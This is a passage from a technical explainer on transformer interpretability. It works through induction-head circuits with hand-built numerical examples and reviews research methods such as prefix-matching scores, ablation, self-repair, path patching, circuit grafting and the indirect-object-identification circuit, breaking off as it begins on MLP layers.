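| 3 | B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | C | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 5 | A | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Head L1H0 is the induction head. Its query comes from slot one, its key from slot two and its value from slot one:

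$$W_Q = 5\begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 4I \end{pmatrix}.$$

At position 5 the query is (0, 5, 0, 0). Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, the head computes

| Source | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (S) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.0066 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
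| 2 (A) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.0066 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 3 (B) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.974 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 4 (C) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.0066 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 5 (A) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.0066 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

The weight on B is $e^5/(e^5+4)$. The weighted sum of the values is (0.007, 0.013, 0.974, 0.007), and W_O multiplies it by 4 and writes (0.03, 0.05, 3.90, 0.03) into slot three. The final vector at position 5 is therefore

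$$(0, 1, 0, 0 \mid 0, 0, 0, 1 \mid 0.03,\, 0.05,\, 3.90,\, 0.03).$$

The unembedding reads only slot three, so these last four numbers are the logits. The softmax gives B a probability of 0.94 and the other tokens about 0.02 each.

Of the four terms in the expansion, only K-composition is non-zero here. The product $W_E^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{g} W_E$, with L0H0 as $g$, is $5I$, so every token has a score of 5 with itself and 0 with every other token. The induction head's OV table is $4I$, so the head copies whatever it attends to. L0H0 has no direct effect on the logits, because the unembedding doesn't read slot two. Without L0H0, though, every attention score in the induction head would be 0, and the logit of B would fall to 0.8, half that of A.

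If L0H0 wrote into slot one instead, position 3 would contain A + B, and a later head could not distinguish it from an A preceded by B. Real models don't have such neat slots, but they also need to keep the copied token distinct from the current one. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) gives a construction with one head per layer, in which the previous-token head's OV matrix turns the copied token into a different vector before writing it.

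### What the start token is for

Now drop S, so that the text is A B C A. The first A has no predecessor, and L0H0 can only attend to the A itself. Slot two of position 1 then contains A, as if another A had come before it. At the final A, the induction head finds two matches:

| Source | Slot two | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | A | 5 | 0.497 |
| 2 (B) | A | 5 | 0.497 |
| 3 (C) | B | 0 | 0.003 |
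| 4 (A) | C | 0 | 0.003 |

The logits are 2.00 for A and 1.99 for B, so each gets a probability of about 0.44. With a start token S, S likewise looks as if another S had come before it. This is harmless because S never occurs again, so no later query matches it.

Another solution is to write nothing at the first position, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) does in a hand-built induction head. The scores for A B C A are then 0, 5, 0 and 0, and B gets 0.98 of the attention. An analyst who runs a model without its usual start token could run into the original problem and see an induction head fail, even though the weights are intact.

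The start token also gives the head a position to attend to when nothing matches. In the example, all four scores at C are 0, so the head spreads its attention evenly and adds 1 to every logit. This is harmless only because each token has appeared exactly once. At B, the head adds 1.33 to the logits for S, A and B and nothing to the logit for C.

The head can instead attend mostly to the start token S when it finds no match, as trained heads do, if a query bias gives S a fixed score of 3 and W_V maps S to zero. At C, S then gets 0.87 of the attention, and the head adds only 0.17 to the logits of A, B and C. When the head does find a match, at the final A, the attention to B falls from 0.974 to 0.865, and the probability of B falls from 0.94 to 0.91. Raising the match score from 5 to 7 would more than reverse these drops.

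In a model with no positional encoding, the start token can also help find the previous token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) builds an induction head for such a model in three layers, where the extra layer uses the start token to work out each token's position. For instance, a head that attends equally to every token up to position $i$ gives the start token a weight of $1/i$.

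### Longer texts and repeated matches

A match score of 5 is high enough for five tokens but not for a thousand. The 4 in $e^5/(e^5+4)$ becomes 999, and the attention to B falls to 0.13. Restoring it to 0.974 takes a score of about 10.5. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a general bound for a sequence of length $n$. If one source's score exceeds all others by at least $\gamma$, the attention weights differ from full attention to that source by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total. The gap in scores therefore has to grow roughly like the logarithm of the sequence length.

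The example also gives each token its own dimension, while a head in GPT-2 small has to compare 50,000 tokens using 64 numbers. With random directions in 64 dimensions, two different tokens typically overlap by about 0.125 in magnitude. If a true match scores 5, a wrong token would score around 0.6 or −0.6 instead of 0, so the true match would need a somewhat higher score to stand out.

When the current token has occurred several times before, the basic circuit divides its attention equally among the tokens that followed. In S A B A C A B A, the earlier As were followed by B twice and C once, so the two Bs together get 0.66 of the final A's attention and the C gets 0.33. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calls a head that averages in this way a statistical induction head, because its attention reproduces how often each token followed the current one.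 With a gain of 4, the logits are 2.64 for B and 1.32 for C, which make B about 3.7 times as likely as C instead of twice as likely. That gain is too high to reproduce the frequencies, and a model that has to reproduce them must convert them before the softmax.

To copy only the most recent follower, a head needs a small extra score that rises with position but is too small to make up for a missing match. In the trained model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Saanum (2025) found heads that attend more to the last follower, others that attend more to the first, and some whose attention also depends on what came before the repeated token.

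### Matching further back

The variants of the algorithm use different terms of the QK expansion:

| Variant | What the query describes | What the key describes | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic circuit | current token | token before the source | $\text{Id} \otimes A^{-1} \otimes W$ |
| Longer match | token before the current one | token two before the source | $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$ |
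| Positional route | position of the earlier occurrence | source's own position | $A^{dup} \otimes \text{Id} \otimes W$ |
| Masked diffusion, left | token before the mask | token before the source | $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-1} \otimes W$ |
| Masked diffusion, right | token after the mask | token after the source | $A^{+1} \otimes A^{+1} \otimes W$ |

A longer match helps when the current token alone is not enough to settle what comes next. In S A B C D B E A B, the final B has two earlier copies, one followed by C and the other by E. The basic circuit gives C and E a score of 5 each. But only the copy before C follows an A, as the final B does. A head that also has the longer-match term, with the same strength, adds another 5 to C and nothing to E, so C gets 0.993 of the attention.

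This requires one more first-layer head, which attends two positions back. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends the construction to any length. With $k$ first-layer heads that copy the tokens 1 to $k$ positions back, a single second-layer head can compare the last $k$ tokens of the text with the $k$ tokens before each source position.

Elhage and colleagues observed a head in other two-layer models that attends a little further back than the previous token, and suggested this use for it. In their corrected diagram of the model they studied most closely, two induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which suggests the same use there.

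### A route through positions

If a model adds position vectors to the residual stream, heads can move them between tokens like any other content. This allows a second kind of induction circuit, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares step by step with the basic one. Here the first-layer head is a duplicate-token head ($A^{dup}$ in the table), which attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head's W_QK then shifts this position by one, so the query matches the key at the next position. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the query at the second A rather than the key at B.

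In S A B C A, the duplicate-token head at position 5 matches both the A at position 2 and itself. If same-token pairs score 5, it gives about half of its attention to each and copies a mixture of positions 2 and 5. Shifting this mixture by one gives positions 3 and 6. Position 6 doesn't exist yet, so the self-match only halves the strength of the match with position 2. With a separate dimension for each position and a strength of 5 before halving, B gets about 0.75 of the attention. Doubling the strength raises this to 0.97.

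This route doesn't need a start token to avoid a false match. In the sequence A B C A, the duplicate-token head copies positions 1 and 4. Shifting them forward by one gives 2 and 5, but only position 2 exists. It doesn't matter that the first A has no preceding token, because no step uses one.

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. The models in the 2021 paper and models with RoPE don't add them, so their heads have no position vectors to copy. The three-layer construction without positional encoding suggests that a model could still work out positions in its early layers and then use this mechanism.

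Both routes can produce the same attention pattern in the induction head. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that Anthropic defined the term twice. The 2021 paper describes a mechanism in small models, while Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the attended token's logit. A head that passes this behavioural test may use K-composition, Q-composition or both, and an analyst has to look at earlier heads to find out which.

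### Approximate matching

So far $W$ has given a high score only to identical tokens, but the circuit doesn't require this. If the current token has an overlap of 0.8 with A in the directions that $W$ compares, the match score in the five-token example is 4 instead of 5, and B still gets 0.93 of the attention. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models often match and copy similar content as well as exact tokens.

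Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, built a task in which exact matching is impossible. Each input is a sequence of random vectors. The final vector correlates with exactly one randomly placed earlier vector, and the model has to output a transformed version of the vector that follows that earlier one. The transformers that solved the task had 2 to 32 layers and used previous-token heads and induction heads. The previous-token heads always formed in an earlier layer than the induction heads. Gonon and colleagues then froze one model's internal layers and trained only new input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The model adapted quickly, so the heads had evidently not learned a rule specific to the random vectors.

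A language model can match on much more abstract properties. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that works on rhymes. At the end of "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features. The largest contribution came from a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The key again describes what came just before the source. Only the QK circuit is approximate in this example, since the head attended to a line break and promoted a line break, which is a literal copy.

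Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, pair a word with its opposite or "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers mostly copied literally, and the more approximate ones were in the middle layers. A test based on repeated tokens can miss much of what these heads do. The rhyme example uses attributions for one pair of positions, so it explains the score for that pair better than the head's overall behavior.

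### When the query has to come from an earlier head

In all the language models described so far, the current token is visible and its embedding can supply the query. Masked diffusion models instead start from a text with many masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. Every mask has the same embedding, so a head that built its query from the embedding alone would produce the same query at every mask.

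Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only diffusion models, along with ordinary next-token models of the same design. In the two-layer diffusion models, one layer-0 head copies the previous token to each position and another copies the next token, which is possible because these models have no causal mask. Suppose the text contains X A Y in one place and X [mask] Y in another. After layer 0, the positions of A and the mask token both carry the information that X is on their left and Y is on their right. Layer-1 heads match the two positions using this information and copy A to the masked position.

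The matching uses both Q- and K-composition, because the same earlier head helps build the query and the key. Catruna and Radoi checked this in six models with two or three layers. They first removed layer normalisation by fine-tuning, so that they could split the attention scores exactly. For each induction head, the term in which the neighbour head supplied both the query side and the key side contributed 2.7 to 8.3 to the score of the correct source. Every other term contributed less than 2.4.

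Another test used left and right contexts that supported different predictions. The query was X, mask, Y. One earlier passage had X A Q, which matches only on the left, and another had J B Y, which matches only on the right. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Ablating the main previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and ablating the main next-token head shifted it towards A.

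Because the circuit can look in both directions, it copies from later text about as well as from earlier text. Catruna and Radoi measured induction as the gain in the log-probability of the correct token when a random sequence appears twice. The two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 when copying from earlier text and 4.07 when copying from later text, while one-layer models of either type gained almost nothing.

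The diffusion models' only advantage here seems to be access to context on both sides of the mask. When Catruna and Radoi hid the nearby tokens on the right of the mask, the diffusion models' gain was 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the next-token models. With four visible neighbours on each side, the diffusion models' gain was 4.39. Most of the useful context was very close to the mask. One matching neighbour on each side gave a gain of 2.28 and two gave 4.29, while longer matches added almost nothing. The diffusion models also had weaker heads that attend two positions away, which would supply the second pair of neighbours.

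## Testing the induction circuit in trained models

Trained models don't have neat slots like the hand-worked example, so analysts need experiments to find out which heads perform induction and whether the model relies on them. They usually start by using random text to find candidate heads. They then measure the effect of removing those heads, trace the connections between them, and compare each effect with that of doing the same to other heads.

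### Finding candidates with random tokens

The standard probe is a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. On ordinary text, a head might attend to a plausible next word without having matched anything. Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens to exclude this, because only the repetition makes them predictable. If the sequence has $n$ tokens, position $n+i$ repeats position $i$, and an induction head there should attend to position $i+1$. Its prefix-matching score is

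$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} A_{n+i,\,i+1},$$

averaged over several sequences. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, in *What Survives the Reset*, use 16 sequences of 128 tokens. An untrained model scores about 0.006 on them. They call a head an induction head if it scores above 0.3, and a previous-token head if its average attention to the preceding position is above 0.5. Such cut-offs are conventions, since scores in trained models form a continuum. Taking a fixed share of the highest-scoring heads is another option, but it will pick out some heads even in a model that has no induction heads.

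The prefix-matching score covers only half of the behavioural definition of an induction head, which also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copied text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which helped with translation, had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of 0.20. They suspect that later layers have to process the translation head's output before it affects the prediction.

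In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues also checked the scores against the weights. For each earlier head $g$, they computed the K-composition matrix $W_E^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^g W_E$ and weighted it by how much $g$ attends to the previous token. They then added up the results and took the trace. In the hand-worked example, the matrix is $5I$ for four tokens, so the trace is 20. The trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score. The trace would not detect an induction head that works through positions, because such a head uses Q-composition.

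### Removing a head

A high score shows that a head can perform induction, but the model might do just as well without that head. Ablation tests this, and the result depends on what replaces the head's output.

Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular. Zero ablation replaces both with 0, a value the model never produces, and a later layer that needs an input near 5 to work properly may go wrong for reasons unrelated to whether the subject is singular or plural. Mean ablation writes 5 every time, which removes the singular or plural information and leaves the rest. Resampling ablation uses the head's output on some other text, so it writes 4 or 6. Both values are realistic, but the replacement will often match the original, so the analyst has to average over many samples.

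The mean also depends on which texts are averaged. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which was part of what they wanted to remove. So they averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar constant.

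An analyst must also decide whether to let later heads change where they attend. A full ablation recomputes everything after the removed head. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a pattern-preserving ablation, which removes the head's contribution to later heads' outputs but leaves their attention patterns unchanged. In the hand-worked example, fully removing the previous-token head L0H0 lowers the logit of B from 3.90 to 0.8. With the patterns preserved, the logit stays at 3.90, because L0H0 affects it only through the induction head's attention pattern. A pattern-preserving ablation can therefore make a previous-token head look useless.

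### When later parts make up for the loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They start from a head's direct effect $D$, the amount that its output adds to the correct token's logit $\ell$ without passing through any later part. If nothing else responds to the ablation, the logit changes by exactly as much as the direct effect. They define self-repair as the difference:

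$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \ell - \Delta D.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of the models they tested showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average and very uneven from token to token, and sometimes the correct logit rose after the ablation. Even heads in the last layer were partly repaired, with no later head or MLP layer to do it. The final layer normalisation was responsible. With $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ for its scale before and after the ablation,

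$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta D.$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, which makes $\sigma'$ smaller and amplifies everything that remains. If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets well over a third of the drop. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this mechanism accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

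Erasure causes some of the rest. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to erase, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, though the neurons differed between prompts.

Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect may mean either that the head is unimportant or that it is important but has a substitute. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation scale, intervening on single paths, or avoiding zero ablation. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though they call this observation anecdotal.

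### Patching whole activations and single paths

Patching shows what information a part carries. It takes four steps:

1. Choose two texts of equal length that differ in the property of interest.
2. Run the model on one text and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the other text, but replace the output of one part with the saved one, and let all later layers respond.
4. Measure the change in a suitable quantity, such as the difference between two logits.

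If the part's output reaches many later parts, a large change doesn't show which of them used that output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the saved output only to a chosen receiver, such as the queries of one later head, while everything else gets the original output.

In the hand-worked circuit, the text to be changed is S A B C A, and the saved activations come from S C B A A. When L0H0's saved output is sent only to the induction head's keys, the keys encode the preceding tokens of the second text, which are S, S, C, B and A in that order. The query at the final A matches the last of these, so the head attends to that same position and copies A. The logit of B drops from 3.90 to 0.03. Sending the same output to the queries or the values changes nothing. L0H0 therefore affects the induction head through K-composition, which ablating L0H0 could not have shown.

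Patching detects only differences between the two texts. If both contain a repeated name, a head that signals repetition writes much the same output in both, so patching it has little effect. The result also depends on the direction of patching. When two heads can substitute for each other, damaging only one in a good run may do little harm, while restoring only one in a damaged run may fix most of the problem. In Wang and colleagues' version, a "direct" path may also pass through MLP layers, but not other heads, so the receiving head may be responding to something an MLP layer computed.

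A different test replaces the head's attention pattern with an idealised one. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research ran this test on two-layer attention-only models and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating that head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token reversed about 65% of the increase, and adding matches of two tokens reversed another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

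### Controls matched by layer

Removing any group of heads does some damage, and the amount depends on which layers they are in, so the natural control is to remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses this control in models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. It zeroes the 2% of heads with the highest copying scores in each layer and compares the result with zeroing the same number of random heads per layer. This method selects heads even from layers where none performs induction, which dilutes the effect.

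Li and Subramani matched their random control groups to the circuit by type of component as well as by number, because removing a whole MLP layer is a much larger change than removing one head. A control made up only of heads would make almost any circuit with MLP layers look important.

### The 2022 case for induction heads

To test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats means the probability given to the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high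 at the 500th token as at the 50th.

Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Changes in how well the models predicted individual tokens also fitted the explanation. In the Harry Potter passage, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The smeared keys that gave one-layer models a sudden improvement also made the improvement happen earlier in deeper models. Ablations showed that induction heads produced nearly all the in-context gain in small attention-only models, while removing most other heads increased the gain. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted from either ordinary patterns or earlier text. When a model gets worse at the ordinary patterns, earlier text helps more, so the gain can rise even though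 the model is worse.

The evidence for large models was only correlational. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on them and had just 14 or 15 training snapshots of each. They point out that models might learn a general ability to combine heads across layers at this stage, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. The in-context gain also stayed near 0.4 nats from two-layer models to the largest, so it could not have shown whether the mechanism changed later in training.

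The random-vector task of Gonon and colleagues removes some of this uncertainty because it requires only matching and copying. The loss dropped as the previous-token and induction scores rose to nearly 1. In language data, many skills could improve at once, so the same timing is weaker evidence.

### Do induction heads carry few-shot learning?

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and then a new case. Several later studies also linked induction heads to few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova, for instance, reported in 2024 that removing induction heads substantially reduced few-shot accuracy. That year, Singh and colleagues studied which sub-circuits must form before an induction head can.

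Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output for each task over prompts with ten worked examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average for that task. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

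Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. Yet the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. This correlation can make ablation results misleading. Ablating the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. But when the top function-vector heads were spared, the effect was close to that of ablating random heads in models with over a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

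The result was different for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Model size also matters, because in the smallest model the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt note that Singh and colleagues, like Olsson and colleagues, had concentrated on small models.

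Yin and Steinhardt chose the two groups of heads by different criteria, which weakens the comparison. They selected function-vector heads by their causal effect on few-shot prompts and induction heads by where they attend in random tokens. They tested the heads on different tasks from those used for selection, which prevents the simplest kind of leakage, but heads chosen for helping with few-shot prompts still have an advantage on a few-shot test. The random-token probe may also miss heads like the rhyme head in Claude Haiku 3.5. The study shows that literal induction heads are mostly dispensable for few-shot tasks in the larger models, but it is weaker evidence against approximate versions of induction. Andy Arditi also argued in 2026 that induction circuits can explain another form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up new representations from its context.

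Induction heads may still help models acquire few-shot learning. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads might do both jobs throughout training, with a shrinking share of their attention going to induction. That explanation fits less well with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. As a next test, Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form, but nobody in this exchange has done so yet.

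### Building the circuit into a model

Fittschen and colleagues tested an induction circuit by putting it into models that didn't have one. They trained a 127-million-parameter model with 12 layers and RoPE on 100 million words of English, then discarded its embeddings, unembedding and tokenizer and trained the remaining body on new English text. After 30 million words, this model had a median perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for models that started from random weights. The body had therefore kept something useful from its first training that didn't depend on the original vocabulary.

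The donor's circuit starts in layer 0, where three heads copy the current token into the residual stream at high strength. The layer's MLP, MLP0, reads this and writes a vector with a large constant part, which is the same at every position. Its output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n \text{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)\,d_n,$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. If a neuron's input vectors $g_n$ and $u_n$ point in similar directions, the product is positive on average, and if they point in opposite directions, it is negative. The output vectors $d_n$ lean towards a shared direction in neurons with a positive average and away from it in neurons with a negative one. A negative number times a vector that leans away is a push towards the shared direction, so 2,080 of the 2,688 neurons push the same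 way.

Ablations show how much the later heads depend on this constant:

| Change to the donor | Previous-token score of L1H8 | Prefix-matching score of L5H8 | Loss on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| MLP0 set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| MLP0 replaced by its mean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Layer-0 attention set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

Both heads keep their attention patterns when MLP0's output is replaced with its mean, although copying gets somewhat worse. Zero ablation removes the mean too, so on its own it would suggest that both heads need whatever MLP0 computes about each token.

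The previous-token heads, L1H8 and L4H9, attend by distance alone, using nearly unchanging queries and keys that come mostly from this constant. In each head, the eight fastest of the 32 rotary pairs make the attention score peak one position back. Removing them lowers L1H8's score to 0.08, while removing the 12 slowest lowers it to 0.75. The slow pairs barely rotate over short distances and subtract nearly the same amount at every offset. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change a softmax, but here the amount varies because the constant is stronger at some positions than at others, and the scores scale with it. Suppose the fast pairs give 5 at one position back and 4 at two back. If the key two back is 1.5 times as strong, its score is 6, higher than the previous token's. When the slow pairs subtract 4, also scaled by the strength of the key, the scores become 1 and 0,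 so the previous token scores higher however strong the other key is.

The induction heads match tokens by content, and 84–88% of the squared norm of their queries and keys is in the slow pairs. The previous-token heads supply their keys. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads, the prefix-matching score of L5H8 fell from 0.70 to 0.01, so no later component compensated.

Fittschen and colleagues then copied parts of the donor into randomly initialised models ("grafting"), and separately replaced the same parts of the donor with new random weights. The table gives the share of the donor's gain that each model still had after 30 million words of training:

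| Parts | Only these copied | Only these replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| Layer 0 and 2 previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| Layer 0 and 4 induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| Layer 0 and all 6 heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and 6 random heads from the same layers | 37% | 28% |
| The 6 heads without layer 0 | 15% | 59% |

Adding the circuit heads to layer 0 gains 65 percentage points, compared with 23 for the random heads. Layer 0 and the six heads each achieve little alone, as expected if the heads need the constant and the copied tokens. But the graft includes all 12 heads of layer 0 and its MLP, about 7.7% of the model's parameters, so it is not a minimal circuit.

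Copied weights could contain knowledge of English as well as the circuit. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit by hand into random weights, using statistics and head positions from the donor but none of its weights. Before any training, the four hand-built induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81. After training on 30 million words, the median perplexity was 70.5, an improvement equal to 102% of the donor's gain. The extra 2% is within the variation between runs. A working induction circuit can therefore account for the whole early advantage.

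Models without a donor form their own induction heads after roughly 15 to 30 million words, and by 300 million words the donor's advantage shrinks to about 1%. Fittschen and colleagues tested grafting and the hand-built circuit at only one training length, with three runs each, in one small architecture. They measured perplexity but not few-shot learning, so the result doesn't settle the dispute over function-vector heads. The circuit matches only one preceding token, while heads in larger models may match longer or more abstract patterns.

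### A larger circuit and how specific it is

Induction heads also take part in larger circuits, where they can play a different role. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small continues texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such cases, and the average difference is 3.56.

They worked backwards from the output with path patching. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three "name mover" heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which attend to "Mary" and copy it. They then patched the paths into these heads' queries and found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". Those four heads depend on heads that detect the repeated name, some of which are induction heads. At the second "John", the induction heads attend to the token after the first "John",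 just as they do in random text. But later heads use their output as a signal that the name has occurred before, and where, rather than to predict the next word.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The heads in one group, the backup name movers, normally have little effect, but they start copying "Mary" when Wang and colleagues remove the regular name movers. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removing the name movers to these two heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Because of both effects, an analyst who ablated only the name movers would underestimate their contribution.

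Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit of 26 attention heads could do the task alone, whether it contained every head involved, and whether it contained any unnecessary ones. The circuit did well overall but failed the hardest tests. The researchers also left all MLP layers intact. Removing a single MLP layer usually did little harm, but removing every one after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are not a complete explanation.

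Li and Subramani used automated search to find circuits in five models on six tasks, including this one. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked heads and MLP layers with two fast approximations to patching and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. These circuits were consistent, containing a median of 89% of the parts kept for each example with one method and 78% with the other. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a matched random group.

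The circuits were much less specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points with the other method. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP layers. When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons instead, the gap grew to 27–29 points, except on the name task, where removing the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy. However, the neuron circuits covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for each example. Circuits made of learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like the neuron circuits.

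The choice of search method also made a large difference. The circuits that two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, less than the 56% overlap between circuits that a single method found for different tasks. This is a problem for any claim to have found *the* circuit for a task. It applies less directly to the 26 heads in GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues identified them by hand and left out MLP layers, which were the parts that different tasks shared most. Li and Subramani did not test that circuit. To check whether it is specific to the task, one would have to remove the 26 heads and compare the damage on unrelated tasks with the damage from removing random heads in the same layers.

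## What MLP layers read from and write to the residual stream

The circuits in the previous sections consist mostly of attention heads, but MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer's layers. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on these layers "a major weakness", and Chris Olah, a coauthor, called it the paper's biggest weakness in notes he added in 2023.

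### A neuron as a reader and a writer

A neuron takes the dot product of the normalised stream with its input vector, applies a nonlinear function φ, and adds the resulting multiple of its output vector to the stream. The layer's output is the sum over all its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n \phi(w_n \cdot x + b_n)\, d_n.$$

Here $w_n$ is a row of $W_{in}$, $b_n$ is a bias and $d_n$ is a column of $W_{out}$. If φ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, a neuron adds $2d_n$ when its input is 2 and nothing when its input is −2. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU.

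Most current models use gated neurons like those in the grafting experiments, with two input vectors, $g$ and $u$. Each neuron adds

$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\, d.$$

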